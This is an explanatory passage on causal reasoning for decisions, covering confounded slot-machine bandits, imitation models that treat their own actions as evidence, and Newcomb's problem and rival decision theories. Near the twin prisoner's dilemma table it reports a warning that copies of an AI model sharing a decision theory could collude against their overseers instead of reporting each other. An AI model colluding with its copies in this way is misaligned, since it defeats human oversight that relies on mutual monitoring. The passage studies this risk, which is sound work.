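With two machines, one can calculate the missing payout from the two sets of data that looked uninformative separately. In the trial, machine 2 paid 0.30 on average. Half of those players were inclined to play it anyway, and the casino's records show that such players win 0.15 of the time. Writing q for the payout to the other half,

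0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

so q is 0.45. With three machines this no longer works. The trial average for machine 2 then also includes gamblers inclined to machines 1 and 3, which leaves two unknown payouts and one equation.

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose to measure the inclination directly. Someone stops the gambler just before she pulls the lever, notes which machine she was about to play, and then assigns her a machine at random. Over many plays, this gives the payout of every machine for every inclination.

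Unlike the question about the late delivery robot's other route, the casino question needs only the gambler's inclination before each play and one result after it, so an experimenter can record both. The method assumes that stopping the gambler doesn't change her inclination and that she would have acted on it.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, Bareinboim and colleagues measured how many fewer expected wins each strategy had than a player who could see the hidden conditions. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far, fell short by 150 wins. The shortfall dropped to 11 when it learned separate payouts for each inclination, and to less than 1 when it also started from the records of ordinary play and gave extra weight to the machine that looked better. The records help because they already contain the payouts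 for following an inclination, so the agent only has to learn the payouts for going against it.

In a second casino, machine 1 has the higher win rate in the records (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 has the higher win rate in a trial (0.375 against 0.35). Switching is again the best strategy and wins 45% of the time.

Following an inclination is sometimes better than going against it. A delivery robot that cannot see the weather, for example, would do best to ask the human driver which route she was about to take, and then take that one. The driver avoided route A in storms, so her inclination is an effect of the weather and gives the robot information about it.

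In a SCIM, the inclination is a chance node, which may share hidden causes with the result. An information link runs from the inclination to the decision, which comes later and shares no hidden causes with the result.

### What later work adds

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that can use the inclination is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, because a policy that can use the inclination can also ignore it. If no hidden cause connects the inclination with the results, the two policies do equally well.

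They can also do equally well when there is a hidden cause. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where a physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest 20% of patients and treatment 1 to the rest. In one version of the example, treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of all patients and treatment 1 only the youngest 30%, so treatment 0 is at least as good for everyone. The records make treatment 1 look better, because it cures 37.5% of those who get it while treatment 0 cures none. An agent that knew which treatment the physician preferred for each patient would still give everybody treatment 0, because that treatment would cure half of the patients for whom she prefers treatment 1, and neither treatment would help the oldest 20%.

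Bareinboim and colleagues extend the rule to long sequences of decisions, where each choice depends on the current state and on what the agent was inclined to do in that state. The inclination may also belong to a person whom the system replaces. For example, an automatic system may reorder a shop's goods by looking only at the stock, while the manager's intended order reflects things the system cannot see, such as what customers have been asking for. Asking the manager for her intended order every time would capture that information but save her little work. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore give a planning method for a system that may ask only a limited number of times.

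Park and Lee study which counterfactual actions are worth trying when an agent does not yet know their results. Some of these actions require an experimenter to give two parts of a system different values of the same variable in the same case, which is not always possible. Given a list of what the experimenter can do, their method removes actions that cannot be better than the remaining ones and always keeps at least one optimal action.

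### An expert who knows where the prize is

The gambler does badly by ignoring what her inclination reveals. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and infer too much from its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model then learns to predict her records, which include the box she opened and what she found in it, but not what she knew beforehand.

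The model predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2. Given that she has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct about the expert.

Suppose the model acts in her place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it draws a box at random from its own predictions and opens box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did with hers, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the prize is there only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a delusion.

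The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. A random draw caused the model's choice, so the right calculation is the one for an intervention. The prize is in box 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the model opens, and so

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

We can't tell from the records alone that this is the right calculation. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the expert's records would be identical, and the model's certainty would be justified.

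The error can grow when the agent acts repeatedly. In another example, the expert plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. She pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates her without being told which arm is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss cuts the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. If the model treats its own pull as though she had made it, it also multiplies the odds by 6. Overall the odds double, so the model assigns arm 3 a higher probability of being the best after losing on it.

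In one of three published runs of this kind, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In the second run it settled on arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. In three further runs, the model treated its own pulls as interventions. It tried more of the arms and ended up pulling mostly arm 1 each time.

The same problem can affect a language model, because people who write text often know things that the text doesn't show. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper but lacks the information, so it picks "Maxwell" at random. That answer then becomes part of the context for the next words. In the training data, people who wrote such statements usually knew the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the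 author.

### Treating one's own actions as interventions

Ortega and Braun (2009) had already proposed a remedy in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. They compare the agent to a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more data. She would never use the simulated data to improve her estimates, since it only reflects what the model already contains. But if she sends the simulated data to the source of the real data and receives a reply, that reply is real evidence.

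The agent described by Ortega and colleagues keeps a list of possible worlds, with a probability and a suitable policy for each. At every step it samples a world using these probabilities and takes the action given by that world's policy. It then updates the probabilities based on the environment's response, but does not treat its own action as evidence. They note that this procedure is Thompson sampling, and compare it to the way the brain sends the senses a copy of each movement command, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

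Thompson sampling is also the method that could not beat a coin toss in the casino, because it ignored the gambler's inclination, which the lights and the drink had caused. The agent should record its inclination as an observation and treat the action it finally takes as an intervention. The remedy for the imitator then does not conflict with the advice to the gambler.

A neural network that has only learned to predict the next item in a record cannot simply switch from conditioning to intervening. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method they call counterfactual teaching. The model chooses an action and the environment responds. An expert who knows the hidden fact then gives the action she would have taken at that point, and training raises the probability the model assigns to her action. The history contains the model's own choices, which depend on the hidden fact only through earlier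 observations, so the model learns not to treat them as evidence about that fact.

This method needs an expert who is available during training, because her past records are not enough. If she opened box 1 in some record but the model chooses box 2, the record does not show what she would have found there. A record in which she opened box 2 cannot provide that information, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Collecting more records does not help. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from records alone as an open problem that would require assumptions about the hidden causes.

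The problem disappears when the model can observe everything that guided the expert. It is also small when other observations largely reveal the hidden fact, for example if the boxes are nearly transparent.

### When training on one's own actions helps

Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output ends up in its training data, retraining will confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on its own actions removes its delusions. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether the new data include the results of those actions. If the model opens boxes at random and trains on what it finds, half of the new records show a frog, and its predicted probability of a prize falls to 1/2. If it trains only on its own statements that the box contains a prize, the data contain nothing that would correct its prediction.

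The new records also have to be distinguishable from the old ones. If half of the training data comes from the expert and half from the model, and nothing marks which is which, the model will predict a prize with probability 0.75, which is wrong for both the expert and the model. Ortega and colleagues advise using different symbols for an action the model generated and the same action by someone else.

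Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The experts in the training data always had the whole code. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was trained on their games but had no access to the last five positions. It still predicted that the lock would open once it had set them. After the model was retrained on its own games, with failures labelled as such, the measured gap between this prediction and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Retraining removed most of the false confidence, but the model found the code about as often as before, in 17% of cases instead of 16%.

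In a related error, the hidden cause is who is playing. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows. Everything else loses. Suppose a model learns to imitate the winners among people who pick at random. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so only a third of all wins start with one. The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. It acts as if a random player were going to make the other two picks. But after a first diamond, the model would itself pick two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did.

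Each time the model trains on its own winning games, the odds that it starts with a diamond double, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to an optimal policy, provided the model starts with some chance of taking every action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of training raised their model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

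They suggest that the reinforcement learning used to turn language models into assistants has a similar effect, because it also trains models on their own output. But their experiments used small models and simple games, and they left full-scale language models to future work.

### What language models do with their own output

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong.

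The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The score counted only whether a model had updated the previous total correctly, so mistakes carried forward from earlier turns did not cause the drop. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context. Larger models were still affected by past errors, but models that reason before they answer were not.

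This result looks more like the card game than the delusion of the prize and the frog. The model could see the dictionary and all the words, so there was no hidden fact about the world to infer from its answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more of them. In effect, the model treats its past answers as evidence that the writer is careless.

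The success of reasoning models fits the argument about retraining, since developers train them extensively on their own output. But these models also work out each sum before answering, which alone could explain their success.

Two papers support the narrower point that a model's own text strongly affects what it does next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), editing an agent's written reasoning in a grid world strongly changed which actions it preferred. Editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the agent was had much less effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into a model's context disrupted a counter that the model wrote down and read back at every step, far more than it disrupted the processing of each item. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models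 that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to the statistician's simulated data. It examines language model agents that act in a simulated household and imagine the results of their actions before choosing one. Much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew, and shorter notes recalling past events could provide part of that benefit. An agent that trusts an optimistic simulation may attempt an action that isn't possible yet, so the paper recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model first.

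None of these experiments compares a model that conditions on its own actions with one that treats them as interventions in a setting where the expert acts on a hidden fact. They show that language models can be misled by their own output, but not how much of this is due to the mechanism that Ortega and colleagues describe.

### Evidence from one's own actions

Ortega and colleagues tell an agent not to treat its past actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on sequential decisions, let every agent, including the causal ones, treat them as evidence. An action is evidence about the world only through what caused it, and the two papers make different assumptions about that cause. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the hidden state influences what the agent does, as the gene influences the smoker. In the box example, nothing about the prize influences the model's random draw,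 so the draw is not evidence about the prize.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a faint rattle from the box with the prize influences the imitator's choice, so it opens the right box 60% of the time, but it keeps no record of the sound. After opening a box, it should expect the prize with probability 0.6. If it relied on the expert's records, it would be certain of the prize, and if it treated its choice as a pure intervention, it would assign a probability of 0.5. It could learn the correct figure from a record of its own choices and their results.

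## Newcomb's problem and identical agents: decisions that are predicted or copied

The imitator could not learn anything about the prize from its random draw, because nothing about the prize had influenced the draw. A choice can also be evidence about the world when someone has worked it out in advance. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

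A woman is offered two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. It predicts correctly for 99% of people who take one box and 99% of people who take both.

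If she conditions on her choice, taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and taking two makes it 99% likely that it is empty:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

If she treats her choice as an intervention, the probability that the opaque box is full stays at some value p, because the predictor has already acted. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

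An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and a causal decision theorist takes both. They also disagree about the smoker with the gene, but in that case the causal answer seems right to most people. People disagree much more about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

The predictor can be far from perfect. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that taking one box has the higher conditional value if r × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000, where r is the predictor's accuracy. This is true when r is above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are therefore fairly common. Employers, for example, predict whether their employees are trustworthy and do somewhat better than chance. Someone with access to an AI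 system's source code might predict its behaviour far more accurately.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third way to decide. A functional decision theorist regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of her evaluates the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. So when she imagines taking one box, she also imagines that the predictor expected it. Her expected payoffs are the same as under conditioning, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. But she smokes in the gene case, because a gene does not evaluate her decision function.

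Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment about binding promises to argue that this difference holds even by a causal decision theorist's own standards. If she could bind herself to take one box before the predictor examined her, she would, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would reject an offer to bind herself not to smoke, because that promise would not change her genes.

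Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent is not at fault if she ends up poor. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasoning.

### The decision rule as a variable

The policy comes from outside a structural causal influence model, so the model cannot represent a predictor that has studied the policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this possible by adding mechanism variables, which are extra nodes that represent the model's functions.

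Their model of Newcomb's problem has three ordinary variables, the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. D and P each have an arrow into U. The mechanism variable of D is the agent's decision rule, which we write as F. An arrow runs from F to D, because the rule produces the decision. Another runs from F to the mechanism of the prediction, because an accurate predictor adapts its prediction to the rule. No arrow connects D and P directly. The theories then differ in what they do to this graph:

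- Evidential: choose d to maximise E[U | D = d, observations].
- Causal: choose d to maximise E[U | do(D = d), observations].
- Functional: choose f to maximise E[U | do(F = f)].

Conditioning on D gives information about the rule, and through the rule about the prediction. Intervening on D cuts the arrow from F to D, so the decision no longer gives information about the rule or the prediction. Intervening on F leaves both arrows in place and changes the decision and the prediction together.

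The path test from the earlier sections finds no instrumental control incentive on the prediction, because no directed path runs from the decision to the prediction. That is correct for a causal agent, but an evidential or functional agent gives up $1,000 as though it could control the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work on incentives assumed causal decision theory, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives.

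### When the agent can see the million

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the woman will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. She sees the million. Should she take both boxes?

A causal agent who can see what is in the boxes still takes both. An evidential agent now does too, because her choice tells her nothing new about the contents. The predictor usually foresees this, so agents who take both boxes find the second one empty 99% of the time and average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Agents who leave the $1,000 when they see the million, and take it otherwise, average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An evidential agent would pay someone to blindfold her, since she would then take one box and could expect $990,000.

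A functional agent leaves the $1,000. The formula for her theory contains no observations, so she compares rules by their average results, including cases where the box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues call this property updatelessness. It requires choosing a rule instead of an act, and not conditioning on what one sees. The second requirement is needed because an agent who conditioned on seeing the million would choose a rule that takes both boxes.

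Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people give the opposite answer to a problem with the same structure, Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether her promise to pay is sincere. Causal and evidential agents would see nothing to gain by paying once they were in the city, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. A functional agent would pay, so it usually gets the ride.

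The same reasoning can require an agent to accept a loss it could easily avoid. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer does this, and sends a letter demanding payment, only when it expects the victim to pay. Suppose it mistakenly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while people who pay always receive the letter and lose $1,000. A functional agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, and loses $1,000,000.

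Results like this are a main reason for rejecting the theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) objects to choosing an act one knows to be worse for the sake of its effects in situations that have not occurred. Defenders reply that one should judge a rule by its average payoff over all the situations it covers, and refusing is $100 better on average. They disagree about whether to assess the rule before the letter arrives or the act afterwards, and no calculation within the model settles this.

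The transparent version also shows why the prediction has to depend on the rule. Suppose the predictor predicted only how many boxes the woman would take, and her rule was to take both if the second box was full and one if it was empty. Any prediction would then be wrong. In a graph, the decision and the prediction would depend on each other, and such cycles are not allowed in causal models. Letting the prediction depend on F removes the cycle, because F is fixed before either of them.

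### The same program in two rooms

An agent may also face a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

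An evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates too. A causal agent defects because its choice doesn't affect the twin's, and defecting earns it $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Two causal agents therefore get $1,000 each, when they would have got $1 million each if both had cooperated.

Choosing a rule instead of an act changed the causal agent's answer in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but MacDermott and colleagues show that it does not make the agent cooperate here. In an ordinary causal model, the shared source code is a common cause of the two agents' rules. Changing the rule in one room, for instance by altering the program installed there, does not change the twin's rule in the other room, whereas Newcomb's predictor would have responded to such a change.

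An intervention on the agent's rule supports cooperation only if the model has an arrow from that rule to the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues obtain this arrow by interpreting the intervention as a change in what the source code does wherever it runs. They call this a logical intervention, as opposed to a physical one. A programmer could do something similar by editing the code before anyone installed it, but the agent cannot, because it is only working out what the existing code does. Whether the agent should cooperate therefore depends on whether it should imagine a logical or a physical intervention while deciding.

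Separating updatelessness from logical causation gives six theories.

| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Functional, but conditions on observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
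| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The twin case is realistic for AI systems because developers can run many copies of the same model. Some safety proposals rely on AI systems to police one another, in the hope that each gains by reporting the other's misbehaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents with a suitable decision theory could instead collude against their overseers.

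### Can an agent set its own decision from outside?

A person making a decision is part of the world she is modelling, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor succeeds because her choice has causes. An intervention has no causes in the model, so why should she treat her choice as one?

In *Causality*, Pearl answers by distinguishing acts from actions. An act is behaviour as an observer sees it, and it gives evidence about its causes. An action is an option that someone is still considering, so it cannot yet be evidence of anything.

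The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held a stronger view, that a person who is deliberating assigns no probabilities to her own options. If they are right, she cannot calculate the probability of a full box given one-boxing in the usual way, because that requires dividing by the probability that she takes one box. Evidential theories need her to have such probabilities. Everitt and colleagues require an agent's model to give every action a positive probability, because the agent cannot condition on an event with probability 0. An evidential agent who was certain she would take both boxes could not consider taking one. But the 99% in Newcomb's problem could come from records of other people's choices, so an agent with no probabilities for her own acts could still do the evidential calculation.

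In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that both camps can follow the same rule, maximising expected utility conditional on an event, and that they differ only about which event. It can be the act itself or an intervention that brings the act about. The model represents the intervention as a separate variable with an arrow into the act and no causes of its own. Such an intervention is independent of the prediction, so conditioning on it favours taking two boxes. The dispute is then about whether deciding is an intervention.

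Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extended this proposal to stranger cases, such as time travellers and people with crystal balls. Reuben Stern describes Hitchcock's position as a theory about decision theories, in which a causal model makes explicit what someone assumes about a problem and which question she is asking.

However, the woman in front of the boxes has little reason to think that she is intervening. The predictor has foreseen 99% of earlier choices, and it could not foresee an intervention, which would be independent of everything it had examined. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes how those who take both boxes can reply that only an intervention is a genuine choice, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, she should choose as if she were intervening, even though she is almost sure that she is not.

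Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for Glymour and Meek's proposal.

There may be no intervention to condition on. Suppose the woman's character fully determines her choice, and the predictor errs only because it sees her character imperfectly. Then nothing independent of her character influences the choice. A robot that follows a deterministic program has no such intervention either, but it still has to make decisions.

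Even where an independent influence on the agent's action exists, it may be a poor model of her decision. For example, if random electrical disturbances in her muscles sometimes made her reach for one box, they would count as interventions in the technical sense, but she would not control them.

The last problem arises when someone is unsure which causal model is true. Suppose she gives two models a probability of 0.5 each. In the first, she intervenes to smoke with probability 0.9 and stays healthy with probability 0.9. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. Within each model, the two events are independent. Intervening to smoke is evidence for the first model and raises its probability to 0.9. Conditioning on the intervention therefore raises the probability that she stays healthy from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even though conditioning on interventions was meant to exclude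 this kind of spurious evidence.

Stern's solution requires every option to have the same chance just before a genuine choice. Both models must then give her intervention a probability of 0.5, so it is no longer evidence for either, and the probability that she stays healthy remains 0.5. The drawback is that this is a demanding standard for choice, since upbringing and personality usually make some options more likely than others.

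Schwarz instead evaluates each option within each causal model and weights the results by how probable the agent thought each model was beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full in one model and empty in the other. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each model, so the agent takes both without having to think of her choice as an intervention. This is essentially the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s.

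Pearl's own operation also avoids these three problems. It replaces a function in the model. This is possible even if the function is deterministic, and no event in the world has to cause the replacement. The operation also does not change the probabilities of competing models. But it does not explain why someone who believes her choice has causes should decide using a model in which it has none.

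Information about the future raises a further difficulty for causal decision theory. In Stern's example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking or a genetic condition could cause the low weight, and babies with the condition do much worse. Given the low weight, the condition is a less likely explanation if she smokes, even if an intervention makes her smoke. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives her a reason to smoke, although smoking cannot remove the condition. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern argues that causal decision theorists need a different way of updating on such information, and a different idea of choice to justify it.

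Yudkowsky and Soares think that intervening on the act is a mistake in itself when predictors are involved. Suppose the predictor is perfect and a causal agent has taken both boxes. She believes that if she had taken only one, she would have left with nothing. This means she imagines a case in which the perfect predictor is wrong about her.

They show the harm this can do with a story about Death, who predicts perfectly where people will be tomorrow and meets them there. A man in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs him $1,000. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to him. For $1 he can buy a truly random coin, and letting it decide where he goes gives him a 50% chance of escaping. A causal agent refuses the coin. He treats Death's location as independent of his own, so however likely he thinks it is that Death will be in Damascus, at least one city already seems to offer at least a 50%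 chance of survival. He knows that Death will find him in either city, but he does not use that knowledge when he compares his options.

Spohn later changed sides, arguing in a 2012 article that causal decision theorists should take one box. On his view, a person's decision in effect exists before the prediction, so it can be a cause of the prediction, and thinking about the boxes only reveals it. Neal objects that people sometimes reconsider a question and reach a quite different conclusion.

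### Imposing a decision theory on everyone

People who say that one decision theory does better than another often don't define "better". In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker, perhaps through education, made everybody follow it. He builds a structural causal model of a population, in which each person is one setting of the exogenous variables. The decision theory a person follows and her beliefs about the world are also variables in the model, and together they determine what she does.

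His general results assume that people's beliefs are correct, at least those the theory in question uses, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, the causal theory does at least as well as the evidential one.

A third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as both. Under it, each person maximises her own counterfactual utility instead of the population average. If 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are better off not smoking, and the difference is the same size for everyone, causal agents all smoke and 60% of them get their better result, while under the personal theory everyone does. But the personal theory requires each person to know what would happen to her under both options, which experiments generally cannot show.

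Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. The average winnings under a theory are

$1,000 × P(takes two boxes) + $1,000,000 × P(predictor expects one box).

Causal agents take both boxes, while evidential agents take only one if the predictor is accurate enough. Imposing the causal theory instead of the evidential one raises the probability that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes by some amount Δ. Causal agents then win on average $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000 more than evidential agents, so they do better only if Δ is below $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

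Two predictors with identical records can have different values of Δ, because the record is observational and Δ depends on the effect of an intervention. Suppose one predictor uses only age, sex and education, which happen to be closely related to how people decide. Imposing a new theory changes none of these, so Δ is 0 and the causal theory's average payoff is $1,000 higher. A predictor that watches eye movements or brain activity that depend on how people reason may remain 99% accurate after the change. If it does, Δ is 0.98 and the evidential theory's average payoff is $979,000 higher.

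Sjölander also assumes that theories that lead everyone to the same act produce the same predictions, so the comparison covers every theory that makes everyone take one box or everyone take two. A theory that has people randomise can do better than either. For example, if the predictor always expects the more likely act, someone who takes both boxes with probability 0.49 always finds the million and averages $1,000,490. Nozick excluded this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.

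A policy-maker could use the measure to choose which decision theory to impose on a population. A causal decision theorist can accept that a population of one-boxers would be richer and still take both boxes once the predictor has left. Sjölander leaves out agents who interact, but the same measure would favour cooperation between twins, because imposing a theory on both of them is an ordinary physical intervention that changes both of their acts.

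In Neal's analysis from August 2026, the answer also depends on how the predictor works, but he takes the point of view of a single participant. A realistic predictor could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict whatever most people in that category choose. Neal argues that a participant facing such a predictor should take both boxes, since nothing she thinks while standing in front of them affects what is inside.

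He counts a case as Newcomb's problem only if nothing the participant knows changes the probability that the prediction is right, given her choice. He criticises a published example in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, and even an evidential agent would then take both.

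Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, she cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the prediction. Suppose she thinks each equally likely and cares only about what the real participant receives. On average, choosing one box then gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 by causing the predictor to fill it, and loses 0.5 × $1,000 by leaving the other box behind. So a causal agent takes one box too. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be better still.

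Neal's advice can differ from Sjölander's ranking even for the same predictor. If a policy-maker changed how everyone decides, a predictor with up-to-date statistics would notice that people in each category now chose differently. Δ could then be well above 0.001, and the population would be richer if everyone took one box. But any single participant would still gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, because her own choice would hardly alter the statistics and would come too late to affect what is in her box.

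### If the algorithm had a different output

Functional decision theory, unlike the other two theories, requires working out what would happen if an algorithm had a different output. The output of an algorithm on a given input is a mathematical fact. If it outputs "one box", it could not have output "two boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled anything other than 7336. Philosophers call statements about what would follow from an impossibility "counterpossibles", and they have no agreed theory of them.

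Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory. They would like an operator that makes a logical statement true and updates everything that depends on it, but they do not know how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on the output of its decision function, and they apply Pearl's intervention to that graph. They suggest that the largest open problem for the theory may be how an agent could find the right graph. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also treats the lack of an account of counterpossibles as one of the theory's central difficulties.

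MacDermott and colleagues compare the information each theory requires an agent to have. An evidential agent needs only records of what similar agents did and what they received. A causal agent needs results from an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. An updateless causal agent needs results from an experiment that assigns rules at random. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment would give a functional agent the information it needs.

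The graph seems obvious for exact copies. Levinstein and Soares (2020) hold in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of a function vary together in the situations a functional agent imagines. The graph is harder to draw for near-copies. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) raises the question of whether changing the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.6 would also change that of Claude Opus 4.7. The two models are different functions, and mathematics does not determine how one function would differ if another had an impossible output.

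Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people manage this kind of reasoning in practice. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. Agents also need only a small part of the theory, enough to judge how a predictor's expectation would change along with their decision. The reply is more convincing while the agent does not yet know its output, just as the mathematicians do not know which statement is true. But a functional agent may be nearly certain that it will take one box and still have to consider what would happen if it took two.

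One way to avoid the question is to condition on the decision rule instead of intervening on it. The updateless evidential theory in the table does this. It gives the same answers as functional decision theory in all three problems and requires only records. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The two theories seem to differ only in cases such as the smoker with the gene, and some philosophers doubt that those cases are well defined.

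Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from results, claiming that functional agents do at least as well as others in every fair problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. But they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone punishes anybody who makes the same choice that a copy of a particular functional agent makes. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses while others may escape. They regard this problem as unfair to the agent, but have no general way to construct a matching problem for its rivals.

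*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as at an impasse and proposes treating the theory as one about commitment. For the hitchhiker, this replaces the question about the algorithm with an ordinary causal one, since a commitment to pay she makes in the desert can influence the driver. It helps less with twins already running in separate rooms, because a commitment one makes now has no physical effect on the other.

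## A mouse, a thermostat and a trained policy: testing what counts as a decision

In every diagram so far, the person drawing it chose which node was a decision. That was harmless for a robot choosing a route or a woman in front of two boxes. In a machine learning system, it is often unclear which part decides, and an analysis of incentives that starts from the wrong diagram can reach the wrong conclusion. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

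A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at results could mistake the rock for something that tries to stop the water.

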